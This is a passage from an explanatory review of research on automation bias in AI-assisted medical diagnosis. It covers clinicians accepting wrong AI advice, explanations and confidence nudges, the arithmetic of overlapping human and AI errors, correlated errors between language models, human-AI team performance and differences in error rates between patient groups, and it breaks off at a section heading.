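Research on brain scans suggests that inexperienced readers are the most likely to accept wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall, both with and without AI. The AI falsely flagged some scans, for example by marking normal variations in the shape of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false alarms.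 Among moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar split among 20 radiology residents in Turkey. The residents read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. The ten residents in their first three years of training were 77.3% accurate when the estimate was right and 45.3% accurate when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The ten more advanced residents were almost unaffected.

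| Experiment | Correct advice or standard model | No AI | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, all physicians | 84.9% | Not measured | 73.3% (three of six cases wrong) |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | 79.7% | Not measured | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | 82.3% | Not measured | 45.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, predictions without explanations | 75.9% | 73.0% | 61.7% |
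| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early training | 77.3% | Not measured | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced training | 90.7% | Not measured | 89.3% |

The tasks and scoring methods differ between rows, so the sizes of the drops can't be compared directly. An AI suggestion is probably more likely to sway clinicians on a task where colleagues often disagree, such as assigning an exact BI-RADS category, than on a diagnosis where the evidence provided is clear.

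### Moving part of the way towards the AI

Clinicians often have to give a number, in which case they can accept advice in part. Rosbach and colleagues studied this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can miss a mutation when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts assessed 20 images unaided and, at least two weeks later, assessed the same images with AI help. In each round, they worked on half of the images under time pressure.

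The researchers used a real AI trained on breast cancer images from one dataset and tested it on images from three datasets, including images of bowel cancer. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common type of DNA test. They looked for "negative consultations", in which an expert's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold when working alone but moved to the wrong side with an AI estimate that was also on the wrong side. For example, if a sample contains 22% tumour cells, a pathologist might first estimate 20%, see the AI's estimate of 40%, and settle on 30%. The laboratory may then run a test that the sample cannot support, and a negative result could give false reassurance.

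Negative consultations made up about 7% of the estimates made with AI, close to the 6–11% that an older review found in other specialties. The figure looks low partly because the denominator is all AI-assisted estimates, including the many in which a negative consultation was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The share of wrong advice that misled a correct expert must be higher. But some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, since people also change their minds between two readings without any AI, as Yerushalmy found with X-rays, and no group in this study repeated the task unaided.

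Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved. A common measure, the weight of advice, is the distance a person moves divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The pathologist who goes from 20% to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40% gives the advice a weight of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. The formula is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's, and it can give values below 0 or above 1, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and its influence was greater under time pressure.

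Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring, but giving equal weight to two estimates is often sensible. If the AI is about as good as the expert and its errors are unrelated to hers, the average will usually be closer to the truth than either estimate. They cite research that treats a weight of 0.5 as generally rational for independent, well-intentioned advice, and other research in which people moved only about 30% of the way toward the advice. Their experts also became more accurate overall with the AI. Equal weighting is a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice, and we can't tell from a single average weight whether they do.

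Negative consultations were no more frequent under time pressure, but the estimates in them were further from the truth. Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. These are correlations, so the AI may have made people confident by agreeing with them.

### Why clinicians may not learn from the AI's mistakes

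Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether clinicians notice that a tool is faulty as they use it. They ran two online experiments with 223 people who worked as doctors. The participants treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

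In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The 105 doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20), but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

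The doctors' own choices helped to hide the error. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of the "highly sensitive" group had received the drug. A doctor who kept a rough count of recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, she would have had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

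In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. On average, each doctor left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had few chances to see that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

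The AI did not cause all of this. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better on their own, and Vinas and colleagues had no group without AI labels to show how doctors would have rated the drug without such labels. They can attribute only the 20-point difference between the two groups of patients to the labels.

A doctor could also defend following the AI as a reasonable way to start, since she knew nothing about the disease and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that the experiments can't fully separate bias from sensible deference, but reply that the effectiveness ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries. This seems right, since each doctor had seen 60 outcomes by then. With real patients, she would get slower and less reliable feedback but have much more information with which to question the label.

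Doctors in the first experiment also said how reliable they had found the AI and what they thought of AI in general, but neither answer predicted how much they followed the labels. A hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in AI may therefore learn little about how much they rely on it.

### Explanations

Measures against over-reliance can make clinicians distrust the AI so much that they reject its good advice along with the bad. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of "algorithmic aversion" as well as automation bias. A study can only distinguish better judgment from general distrust if it reports separately how clinicians respond to correct advice and to wrong advice.

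Explanations are supposed to improve clinicians' judgment by letting them review an AI's reasoning. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, US Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for developers to make an AI's logic transparent or explainable for this reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested the idea by randomly assigning half the clinicians in their study to see a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

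One of the trial's biased models predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have warned clinicians that something was wrong. Yet biased predictions still lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with heatmaps, compared with 11.3 points without them. The 2.3-point difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better, so the trial cannot rule out that heatmaps reduced the harm by half.

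The heatmaps also did not seem to discourage clinicians from following good advice. The standard model improved clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 points with heatmaps and 2.9 points without. The trial could check this because it included a standard model, a biased model and cases without AI. The standard model made some mistakes, though, so its results do not isolate the effect of correct advice.

A heatmap leaves much of the interpretation to the clinician, who has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, realise that thin bone is a sign of age, and infer that the model is using age as a shortcut. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Sánchez notes that many explanations are approximations that software computes after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output.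 A persuasive explanation may therefore increase trust without helping clinicians tell a good prediction from a bad one.

These results apply to heatmaps of X-rays. When an LLM writes out the evidence for and against a diagnosis, a physician can compare each point with the patient's record. But a wrong diagnosis can come with a well-written argument, and Jabbour and colleagues' trial does not show how physicians would respond to such an argument.

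### Training and experience

Qazi and colleagues' trial is the most relevant evidence on AI training for physicians, but it can't show whether training works because, as Sánchez notes, every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse with the flawed advice, or about the same. The trial also can't show whether training made physicians reject correct advice, since that too would require an untrained group.

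The content of the training may matter more than its length. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the ten correct suggestions at the start in effect trained participants to trust the AI. *Do as AI say* (2021), an experiment on how physicians respond to advice, suggests instead that clinicians work through selected cases showing a tool's strengths and weaknesses before they use it. They would then know that it tends to fail on, say, blurred images, and could reserve their scepticism for those. The paper presents this as an open question and did not test it.

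Clinical experience looks more protective, but there is little evidence on how much correct advice helps experienced clinicians. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study, advanced residents chose the right next step in 90.7% of cases when the AI was right and 89.3% when it was wrong. They evidently looked at the AI's risk estimates, because their median confidence in them was 5 out of 5 when the estimates were right and 1 when they were wrong. They could tell good advice from bad, possibly because they already knew the answer, in which case they had little use for the advice. The study had no round of unaided cases, so there is no way to know how much the correct estimates helped them.

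The residents' resistance is also hard to reconcile with Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, in which the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell to 45.5%. The difference may have arisen because the residents read written descriptions of the images, so a figure that contradicted the description stood out. The radiologists had to interpret the mammograms themselves, which leaves more room for doubt. Experience may protect clinicians mainly when they can check the advice against clear evidence.

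### Answering before seeing the AI

In interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, a study of how physicians view an AI decision aid, a large proportion of the physicians said they would rather complete their own assessment first and then use the AI's recommendation to question it. One physician instead said the prediction immediately gave them a direction to think in.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice keeps the advice from influencing a clinician's initial search for evidence, but doesn't guarantee that she will judge it well afterwards. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot, and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the rest, with weaker students gaining the most.

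The chatbot's advice made some students' answers worse even though they had already answered on their own. Both these students and those who improved rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They seem to have known that the AI had affected their answers, but not whether it had helped. Hayden and colleagues did not deliberately add errors to the advice or include students who saw it before answering, so their exercise can't show whether answering first reduced the harm from wrong advice.

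An AI may also make clinicians less likely to recheck an answer, even when it doesn't change that answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with an AI and gave reasons for any changes. They sometimes changed their BI-RADS rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, which the researchers call passive reassurance. If the AI and the resident have made the same mistake, the resident may become more certain of it.

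Making clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice can lead them to reject correct advice, and this drawback is clearer for this countermeasure than for most others. Radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study seldom changed their answers to match the AI's, even when it was right, whereas physicians in Everett and colleagues' study often revised theirs. Answering first may therefore reduce over-reliance in one setting by making clinicians stubborn, but lead them to reject correct advice less often in another where they must explicitly reconsider their answers.

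### Confidence signals and the 2026 nudge trial

Clinicians can't check every piece of advice thoroughly, so it would help them to know which advice most needs checking. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output. This works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a study of chest X-rays for a severe form of lung failure, found that this was true to some extent. Physicians were more accurate than the AI on X-rays where the AI had lower confidence, while the AI was often more accurate where physicians were unsure. A clinician who knew the AI's confidence could have used it to decide when to rely on the AI.

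A misleading reliability signal would do harm, though, because clinicians are more likely to accept a wrong answer marked as reliable than one with no mark. This is a particular problem with LLMs, because their output can be as fluent when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right.

The group behind the Pakistani trial therefore took the signal from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians to receive ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with a nudge (a change in how information is presented that leaves people free to choose). All had training in AI, and the trial's registry entry set a minimum of ten hours. Each physician evaluated six vignettes and had the option to consult the recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant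 errors, and this time both groups received them.

The nudge had two parts. Physicians first saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. They then saw each recommendation alongside a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light, where red meant low confidence. The researchers averaged ratings from three LLMs from different model families to produce both signals, which were meant to direct physicians' attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

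Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9; p = 0.016), so the true gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. In the earlier trial, planting errors in half of the recommendations had lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. The nudge may have recovered about half of such a loss, though the two trials involved different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

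This comparison avoids the main weakness of the earlier trial. Since both groups received the same mixture of good and bad advice, the 7.6 points measure what the nudge added. But the figure combines the three flawed vignettes with the three correct ones. Physicians might have gained 15 points on the flawed vignettes and nothing on the correct ones, or gained 20 on the flawed ones and lost 5 on the correct ones because a yellow or red light discouraged them from following good advice. Either pattern would give an average of about 7.5. The overall score can't distinguish them, but separate scores for flawed and correct vignettes could, because every physician saw three of each.

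The mix of right and wrong recommendations also matters for use in a clinic. If the second pattern is correct, the nudge would help when half of the recommendations are wrong, but when one in ten is wrong it would do harm, with an average loss of 2.5 points. Trials plant many errors because a trial with rare errors would need many more physicians, so trials tend to favour remedies that make people suspicious.

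It is also unclear whether the nudge led physicians to scrutinize the AI's recommendations or just to follow the traffic light. Qazi and colleagues present the nudge as a way "to preserve clinical judgment", and a red light may have led physicians to re-examine the case. But the light was in effect another AI opinion on each recommendation, and if it was accurate, deferring to it would have raised physicians' scores without any extra scrutiny. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to plant errors in the traffic light as well, and see whether physicians caught a wrong recommendation marked green or kept a correct one marked red.

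The errors that researchers planted in ChatGPT's recommendations may have been easier for the light to detect than errors in practice, because three other LLMs with good medical knowledge could probably recognise many of them. When ChatGPT makes an error by itself, the cause may be a misleading feature of the case or a gap in the medical literature. The other models might then make the same error and turn the light green.

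## How far AI and human errors overlap, and when two opinions beat one

A clinician and an AI can make the same mistake, just as two language models can. If both wrongly read a scan as normal, nobody has a reason to look again. A second opinion can change a decision only when the two differ, and it improves the decision only if the clinician then picks the right one.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

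For a decision with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot, a short calculation shows how much a second opinion can add. Call the clinician's error rate when she works alone pₕ and the AI's error rate pₐ. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in pₕ × pₐ of cases. In practice some cases are hard for everybody, so errors tend to coincide. The correlation ρ (rho) is 0 for unrelated errors and rises as more of them fall on the same cases:

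P(both wrong) = pₕpₐ + ρ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)pₐ(1 − pₐ))

Suppose the clinician is wrong in 20% of cases and the AI in 10%. Both are wrong in 2% of cases if their errors are unrelated, and in 8% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5. The extra 6 percentage points are ρ × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.5 × 0.12.

What the clinician gains from seeing the AI's answer depends on how she handles the disagreements:

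net gain = P(clinician wrong, AI right) × r₊ − P(clinician right, AI wrong) × r₋

Here r₊ is how often she switches to the AI's answer when it is right and hers was wrong, and r₋ is how often she switches when the AI is wrong and she was right. The formula assumes that she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, but physicians don't always do so. In the data described in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, they abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared in 3.9% of cases.

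| Per 1,000 cases | Unrelated errors | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 180 | 120 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Final errors if r₊ = r₋ = 0.5 | 150 | 150 |
| Final errors if r₊ = 0.8 and r₋ = 0.2 | 72 | 108 |

A clinician who in effect tosses a coin over each disagreement (r₊ = r₋ = 0.5) makes 150 errors instead of 200, a gain of 5 points, however much her errors overlap with the AI's. Each additional shared error removes one chance to correct a mistake and one chance to make a new one, and at these rates the two effects cancel out.

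A clinician who adopts 80% of the right advice and only 20% of the wrong advice does much better, and in her case the overlap in errors matters. Her final error rate is 7.2% if her errors and the AI's are unrelated, and 10.8% if ρ is 0.5. The AI alone is wrong in 10% of cases, so when ρ is 0.5 her involvement makes the results slightly worse, even though she judges advice fairly well.

To be more accurate than the AI alone, she has to overrule it rightly more often than wrongly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that this condition is necessary and sufficient when the AI is the more accurate of the two and the clinician never departs from an answer they share. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated, the table has 180 cases in which she could overrule the AI wrongly and 80 in which she could do so rightly, so she has to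 reject wrong advice at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she rejects right advice. At ρ = 0.5 there are 120 and 20 such cases, and the ratio has to exceed six. She rejects 80% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice, a ratio of four, which is enough when the errors are unrelated but not at ρ = 0.5.

A more accurate AI also raises the required ratio. If the AI's error rate were 5%, the ratio would have to exceed 4.75 even with unrelated errors. Low overlap therefore gives the clinician more chances to correct errors, but it helps only if she can tell good advice from bad.

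### Whether clinicians and AI miss the same cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with language models on 2,133 vignettes from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals solve cases. More than 3,600 physicians, most still in training, had given 40,762 answers. Five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, listed the five most probable diagnoses for each vignette.

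The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34–54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30–38% of the cases a model had missed, most often in first place. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models listed it in 31–51% of those.

Zöller and colleagues emphasise how often physicians and models caught diagnoses the other had missed, but their figures also show considerable overlap in errors. When the best model missed a diagnosis, the physician missed it too about 70% of the time. Both therefore missed about 24% of all cases, compared with about 17% if their errors had been unrelated. The correlation between their errors (ρ) is roughly 0.3, and it is almost the same for the weakest model. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicians, who could enter only one diagnosis while the models always gave five.

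The difference is clearer in which wrong answers they gave. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first, whereas two models that were both wrong did so much more often. The terminology that Zöller and colleagues used to match the answers contains more than 83,000 disorders, so many wrong answers were possible. Two wrong opinions always agree when a decision has only two possible answers, but in open-ended diagnosis they often differ, and the disagreement can at least prompt another test.

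Zöller and colleagues used this scatter to combine the answers. They gave each diagnosis points based on its rank on each list and the past accuracy of the physician or model that proposed it. Correct diagnoses tended to get points from several sources and wrong ones from only one. One physician combined with one LLM did better than either alone, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Groups did better still. Five physicians together named the correct diagnosis in 55–65% of the cases a model had missed, while the models found only 17–32% of those the five physicians had missed.

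Nobody in this study saw anyone else's answer, so there was no anchoring or sycophancy, and nobody had to decide whom to believe. The study therefore measures how much useful information two independent opinions contain. A doctor who reads an AI's list may use much less of that information. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they measured an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

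Newer systems still share some failures with physicians. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems on 150 primary care cases. All five gave a wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who answered was wrong too. Such cases may be very hard, lack a crucial finding, or have a doubtful reference answer. Whatever the reason, a second opinion from any of these AI systems or physicians would not have helped.

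Researchers need to measure overlap before the clinician sees the AI's answer, because the advice can create shared errors. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists working with an AI missed the diagnosis in 35 of 920 reviews, and in 19 of these the AI was also wrong. The errors the AI induced came from only six cases, most of which pathologists had diagnosed correctly without it. All six had low AI confidence scores and showed artefacts, awkwardly angled cuts or unusual presentations.

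Agreement is also less reassuring when errors overlap. In the worked example, a shared answer is right 97% of the time if errors are unrelated and 91% if ρ is 0.5. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* reports that, in a small sample, an AI and radiologists agreed on how far a rectal tumour had spread in 35 of 46 patients and were right in 33 of those 35. The radiologists overstated the spread in seven of their eight errors, perhaps out of caution, while the AI overstated it four times and understated it five times.

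### Kinds of error

AI and human errors overlap incompletely, partly because they have different causes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on how hospitals should audit error overlap, describes human failure as dependent on the clinician's state. It cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. The survey can't show that either caused the errors, since physicians may also feel burnt out after making a serious mistake. Clinicians also give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently.

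They may also settle on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives, which is known as premature closure. The lower rate of clot testing that Ly and colleagues found fits this description.

LLMs don't get tired, but they make errors that would be strange in a colleague. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites studies in which they invented content, changed their answers when the same clinical information came in a different order, and accepted unsafe premises in a question. A clinician's involvement does not necessarily remove invented or mistaken content. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, a meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found that the quality of documentation improved when clinicians worked with LLMs, but factual error rates remained at about 26–36%.

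Asking an LLM the same question again may correct few of its errors, even though its answers vary from run to run. In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 11 models each answered every case three times, and the majority answer was wrong 358 times in total. For each model, between 0 and 11 of these cases had at least one correct run. Even if every model had 11 such cases, all three runs would have been wrong for about two-thirds of the 358 errors.

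Whether a second opinion catches an error depends largely on what caused the error. A radiologist at the end of a night shift may miss a fracture because of fatigue, which does not affect an AI. A doctor who has just examined the patient can tell when an AI's summary includes a swollen calf that the patient does not have. When the cause is in the case itself, such as a blurred image or an atypical presentation, it is more likely to mislead both the doctor and the AI.

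Biases that share a name can also work differently. Clinicians and LLMs both show anchoring bias, but a clinician may rely too heavily on her first impression and an LLM on whatever came first in its prompt, so they may err on different patients. But LLMs learn mostly from text that people wrote, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* warns that they may absorb the rules of thumb that mislead clinicians. It recommends that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases, which seems right because the estimates vary widely.

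### A second AI as a check

If clinicians have too little time to check an AI, another AI could do it, but different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In one set, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another set, with 349 models and usually more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

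Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, which still helps, but a second one is less likely to disagree with the first when the first is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another's answers. Each model overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers itself. This supports the concern about the traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' nudge trial.

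Studies outside medicine find similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, and gives 0.1–0.3 as typical among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

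The medical evidence is more encouraging. In Zöller and colleagues' study, combinations of LLMs generally matched or beat the best single model. In the primary care comparison, at least one of the four other models had the right leading diagnosis in 19 of the 27 cases that Doctorina, a clinical system, got wrong. A doctor who consulted a second model would often have seen a disagreement, but would still have had to decide which model to believe.

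Another approach is to have one model play several specialists who discuss the case. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Consilium* with eight models on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the model gave structured answers, the report after the discussion scored higher than the lead specialist's initial opinion on all five shared criteria. But because the same model played every specialist, a gap in its knowledge would affect all of them. An LLM also did the scoring, although the researchers had calibrated it against physicians' ratings. The researchers cite other work in which pressure to reach consensus suppressed a correct minority view.

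### Teams compared with AI alone

A trial in late 2023 did most to start the argument about AI working alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) gave 25 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual references and another 25 the usual references only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and chance could easily explain the adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

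The researchers refined the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own, often with little experience. The physicians may therefore have received worse advice, so their results don't show that they ignored right answers. The 92% also comes from only three runs on six vignettes, and the model's lead over physicians without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. When Everett and colleagues later gave physicians a ready-made prompt and a structured way of working, neither the AI-first nor the AI-second group differed significantly from the AI alone.

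*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, many of them outside medicine, by expressing each result in standard deviations. On average, teams of humans and AI outperformed humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

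The average combines two opposite results. When humans alone were better than the AI, the team outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People who classified birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. People who looked for fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been more accurate if they had always copied its answer.

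Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI. Another reason, from the arithmetic above, is that when the AI is much better than the person, even a good judge of advice has few errors to correct and many chances to overrule the AI wrongly.

According to epocrates, Emanuel and his co-authors rely on both Vaccaro and colleagues' split and Goh and colleagues' trial in their case for autonomous AI. The split supports them for tasks where AI is clearly better, but it supports keeping clinicians involved in all other tasks. It also reflects only the ways of working that the experiments allowed. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, argues that their designs paid too little attention to human learning. Clinicians who learned where an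 AI tends to fail might get better at overruling it, although feedback on every case did not help the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments.

A meta-analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working alone, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that simultaneous review, in which clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment, outperformed a sequential hand-off. If that result compares one group of studies with another, as is common in meta-analyses, differences in tasks or AI systems may explain it.

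The counts that Campagner and colleagues collected from seven clinical studies can show why a team failed, which averages like these can't. In all seven studies, clinicians answered first and then saw the AI's advice. The correlations and switching rates below are calculated from those counts.

| Task | AI | ρ | r₊ | r₋ | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
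| Knee MRI | Simulated | 0.04 | 16% | 9% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 0.35 | 41% | 14% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 0.01 | 81% | 10% | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | Simulated | 0.16 | 37% | 15% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | Simulated | 0.37 | 34% | 15% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 0.13 | 34% | 22% | 83% | 80% | 84% |
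| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Real | 0.36 | 77% | 36% | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Teams were more accurate than either member in the three studies where clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI, and fell between the two in the other four, which matches Vaccaro and colleagues' split. In five of the seven studies the researchers simulated the AI, so the overlap between its errors and the clinicians' reflects where the researchers placed its errors. Only the switching rates in those five studies are evidence about clinicians.

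The knee study shows that low overlap between human and AI errors does little by itself to improve accuracy. The radiologists and the AI were both wrong in only about 5% of readings, so someone who always chose the correct reading when the two disagreed would have been about 95% accurate. The radiologists reached 77% because they rejected 84% of the advice that would have corrected them.

In the four failures, clinicians rejected between 59% and 84% of the right advice that contradicted them. The knee radiologists held out against the AI 440 times and were right 202 times, slightly less than half. These counts, which come from Campagner and colleagues, don't fit their suggestion that the failures were a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from intervening. Committing to an answer first may have made the clinicians more stubborn, as it seems to have done with Fogliato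 and colleagues' radiologists.

The spinal X-ray study has the most impressive result, a gain of 9 points over the better member of the human-AI pair, but it used only 12 images. In 26 of 288 decisions, the orthopaedists also changed an answer that the AI had agreed with, and 16 of those changes were for the worse.

Clinicians can be very good at overruling an AI when they are better at the task than it is. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services with radiologists who could see the AI's results, using the same CT scans to look for bleeding inside the skull. The AI services missed 45 of about 1,100 bleeds and raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 12 bleeds and raised 4 false alarms. The radiologists must therefore have found at least 33 bleeds that the AI missed and dismissed at least 289 of its false alarms. The study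 did not test radiologists without the AI, so they might have done just as well unaided.

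## Which patients AI errors and human errors fall on

Error rates like these cover all patients at once. Two readers may each miss 10% of cancers, yet one may miss them evenly across the population while the other mostly misses cancers in Black women. Group bias is a difference in error rates between groups of patients. For missed disease, the relevant rate is the false negative rate (FNR), the share of people with the disease whom the clinician or the AI fails to identify:

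gap = FNR_A − FNR_B

A positive gap means a sick patient in group A is more likely to go undiagnosed than one in group B. The same subtraction gives the gap for false alarms.

A tool can be more accurate than clinicians on average and still widen the gap between patient groups. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease, 200 in group A and 800 in group B.

| | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Missed overall | Gap |
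|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 48 (24%) | 160 (20%) | 208 (20.8%) | 4 points |
| Tool 1 | 60 (30%) | 80 (10%) | 140 (14%) | 20 points |
| Tool 2 | 40 (20%) | 80 (10%) | 120 (12%) | 10 points |

Tool 1 misses 68 fewer people overall than the clinicians do, but 12 more in group A. Group B is four times as large, so its improvement outweighs group A's losses in the average. Tool 2 also widens the gap in error rates between the groups, but it misses fewer people in both. Whether someone objects to Tool 2 depends on whether they compare group A's error rate with group B's or with the rate under group A's current care.

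Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, take the second view. They argue that equal results across groups may be impossible because, for example, dense breast tissue makes cancer harder to detect. Their standard is that AI should not do systematically worse for any group than current care does.

### Where an AI's bias comes from

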